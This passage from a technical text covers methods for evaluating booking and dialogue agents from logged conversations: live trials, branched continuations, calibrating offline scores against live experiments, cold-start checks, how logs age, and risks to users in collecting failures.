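Williams and Young used this method for 144 conversations about a fictitious town. With no added errors, 83% of conversations were complete within the time limit. The figure was still 83% when 32% of the words were wrong, but it fell to 77% when 46% were wrong and to 42% when 63% were wrong.

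When the person playing the agent misunderstood something and carried on without noticing, users gave an explicit sign of trouble in at most about a fifth of their next turns. Mostly they just asked for something else, so an evaluator that looks only for complaints would miss most of these failures. These users could not check the information they received, so real customers might object more often, especially once they discovered a mistake.

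Each conversation occupies a user, an agent and a typist for up to ten minutes, sometimes longer. The method records what customers do after a misunderstanding, but a person still makes the repairs. A program that asks the same question three times would lead to conversation states that this corpus doesn't contain.

### Live trials and branched conversations

A small live trial records the target agent's own failures. A hundred booking conversations take participants less than eight hours in total. These conversations then become part of the log for evaluating other agents, as the 2,400 conversations in the ENIGMA experiment did.

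A developer can concentrate this effort on the states that matter by starting new conversations from the middle of old ones. Gonuguntla did this with software agents. Her experiment took about 900 runs, partly because each model switch needed a control run. Five switches changed whether the agent solved the task. None of the 359 control runs changed the result, so the switches probably caused the changes.

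A paid participant could read a recorded conversation up to a certain point and then continue it as the customer with the target agent, much as MultiWOZ contributors took over conversations that others had begun. Suppose the developer starts from points just before the confirmation. If the target agent skips the confirmation 40% of the time there, about 250 continuations would produce 100 skipped confirmations. Human agents who skip it 1% of the time would need 10,000 conversations to produce as many.

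The continuations estimate how well the target agent does from those states, but not how often it reaches them. A participant who has only read about an agent's earlier mistakes may also be more patient than a customer who experienced them.

### Calibrating an offline score against live experiments

Developers who run live experiments regularly can learn from them how an offline score relates to the real result. Li and colleagues, whose raw classifier score often pointed the wrong way, described such a method in September 2026. Their correction predicts the live change in how often people use Meta's assistant as a weighted sum of four quantities known before the experiment:

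$$\hat\Delta=\sum_{k=1}^{4}\beta_k z_k$$

The formula's inputs include the change in the classifier's score and whether the new version's model is in a higher, lower or the same capability tier. The researchers chose the formula using 552 comparisons from 19 experiments, then fixed its weights and applied them to later experiments.

The main test covers 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. The method predicts an effect only when its uncertainty range excludes zero, which happened in 75 comparisons. The live experiments showed a clear effect in the predicted direction in 58 of these and an unclear result in the other 17. They showed 68 clear effects in total, so the method missed ten. Its F1 score, which accounts for both kinds of error, was 81.1%, compared with 34.3% for the raw classifier.

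Most of this improvement comes from the model's tier:

| Comparisons | Number | F1, raw score | F1, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models of different tiers | 35 | 3.0% | 97.1% |
| Models of the same tier | 78 | 63.0% | 66.7% |

In an earlier batch of experiments, a version of the formula that used only the tier scored 97.8%. Within a tier, the 3.7-point gain could be due to chance. Yet the team mostly uses the score to choose between training checkpoints and between system prompts, which are largely comparisons within one tier. A developer comparing two versions of one booking agent can expect the more modest within-tier result.

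The method has other limits. Each candidate writes only one reply in the main test, so the test misses failures that build up over several turns. Adding three simulated turns raised the F1 score from 68.2% to 81.9% in one set of experiments, but the gain in a broader set was uncertain. The researchers chose how to analyse the results after they knew them, although they had made the predictions beforehand. The classifier predicts whether a user will return within six hours, but a user may return because the assistant was helpful or because it wasn't. Li and colleagues warn that engagement doesn't measure users' welfare, and use the score only to decide which candidates to test live.

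A booking service could instead calibrate against correct bookings, but it would first need many live experiments, because two or three tested agents are too few to fit four weights.

### Checks before trusting an offline score

If a developer scores a new booking agent using 2,000 logged conversations with an older one, an effective sample size of only 50 is enough to show that the score is unreliable. Even if the effective sample size is high, the logs may still lack some kinds of conversations that the new agent would have.

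The developer can then have the new agent write replies in the logged states, and count those with no near match among the older agent's replies in similar states. Comparing what the replies do, and which dates and prices they contain, is better than comparing their wording. Even if only 3% of replies are unmatched, about 26% of ten-turn conversations would contain at least one, assuming unmatched replies occur independently.

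This count covers only states that the older agent reached. To check the new agent's states, the developer needs a pilot in which that agent holds whole conversations, and a classifier that distinguishes the pilot conversations from logged ones. Malmir and colleagues developed this check for advertising. Their term "cold-start mass" means the share of a new system's choices that are very rare in the log. In their simulations, an ordinary model trained on the log picked the best of several candidates 96% of the time when the average cold-start mass was about 12%, but 67% of the time when it was about 43%.

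For the booking agent, the check could go as follows:

1. The developer collects 200 pilot conversations with the new agent and trains the classifier on 100 of them and 100 logged ones.
2. The classifier reads the other 100 pilot conversations and gives each a probability of coming from the log. A probability below 0.1 means that such a conversation is more than nine times as common with the new agent as in the log.
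3. Twelve conversations fall below 0.1, so the cold-start mass is about 12%.
4. Suppose the log suggests that the agent succeeds in 90% of the other conversations. Its overall success rate is then between 0.88 × 0.90, or about 79%, and 91%, depending on the other twelve.

Malmir and colleagues also give a rule for choosing among candidates. When scores run from 0 to 1 and data are plentiful, picking the best candidate offline loses at most about twice the largest cold-start mass among them. In this case the bound is 24 points. If the developer can accept a loss of at most five points, the mass has to be 2.5% or less, so this agent needs a live test. A pilot with no unfamiliar conversations among 100 wouldn't be enough, because the true share could still be 3%. Ruling out a share above 2.5% with 95% confidence would take about 120 conversations with none unfamiliar. The result also depends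 on the classifier, which can miss a difference as small as that between "not before 6 p.m." and "before 6 p.m."

The most direct check is for the developer to take an agent whose live score is known, leave its conversations out of the log, and estimate its score from the rest. Malmir and colleagues did this with advertising systems that had each served real users. Their best method picked the best of five candidates in 44% of trials, compared with 20% for random guessing. The candidates were almost equally good, and with one method the top two swapped places in 24 of 50 trials, so the researchers concluded that this choice needed a live test.

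Plain importance weighting had an average error of 4% in the same experiment, but it picked the best system 24% of the time. A developer ranking agents therefore has to check the ranking as well as the accuracy of the scores. The held-out agent should also differ from the logged agents about as much as the new agent does, because success with a near-copy is weak evidence that the method will work for a replacement built on another model.

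### How logs age

A log that passes these checks for one agent may fail them for the next. Sanders, Le and Garofolo (2002) compared two years of Communicator data and found that speech recognition errors reduced task completion about half as much in 2001 as in 2000. They attribute this to better strategies for completing a task despite the errors. Someone who used the 2000 logs to evaluate a 2001 system would probably have overestimated how much recognition errors reduced task completion.

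Newer agents also fail in new ways. Conversations in which older agents misheard dates are little help in evaluating an agent that understands the date but cancels a ticket without being asked.

The customers can change too. When Henderson and colleagues divided the 2001 conversations into an earlier and a later half, the halves gave very different results, apparently because the early users differed from the later ones. They then divided the users at random, which made the comparison between agents more stable but removed the effect of time from the test. To find out how well a log will predict next month's results, a developer should hold back the most recent conversations and try to predict those.

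### The risk to users

Collecting failures on purpose means giving some people a worse service. Singh and colleagues limited the risk by letting NJFun choose only between options that made sense in the conversation, so users could always complete the task. They also told participants that the system's behaviour might change. But restricting the options also limited what the log could contain. NJFun could confirm too much or too little, but it could never say goodbye in the first turn, so its log has no evidence about how people react to that.

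An agent can suitably choose at random between reasonable replies when talking with real customers, but deliberate mistakes are better made with paid participants and a test database, so that no one loses a real ticket. *ConvApparel*, for example, paid shoppers to talk with a deliberately unhelpful assistant.

Paid participants have less reason to be angry, so the developer also needs conversations in which a live agent accidentally failed real customers, including calls in which the customer hung up. These recordings are easy to discard by mistake because a short conversation with no outcome looks like bad data. The MultiWOZ team corrected or deleted such conversations.
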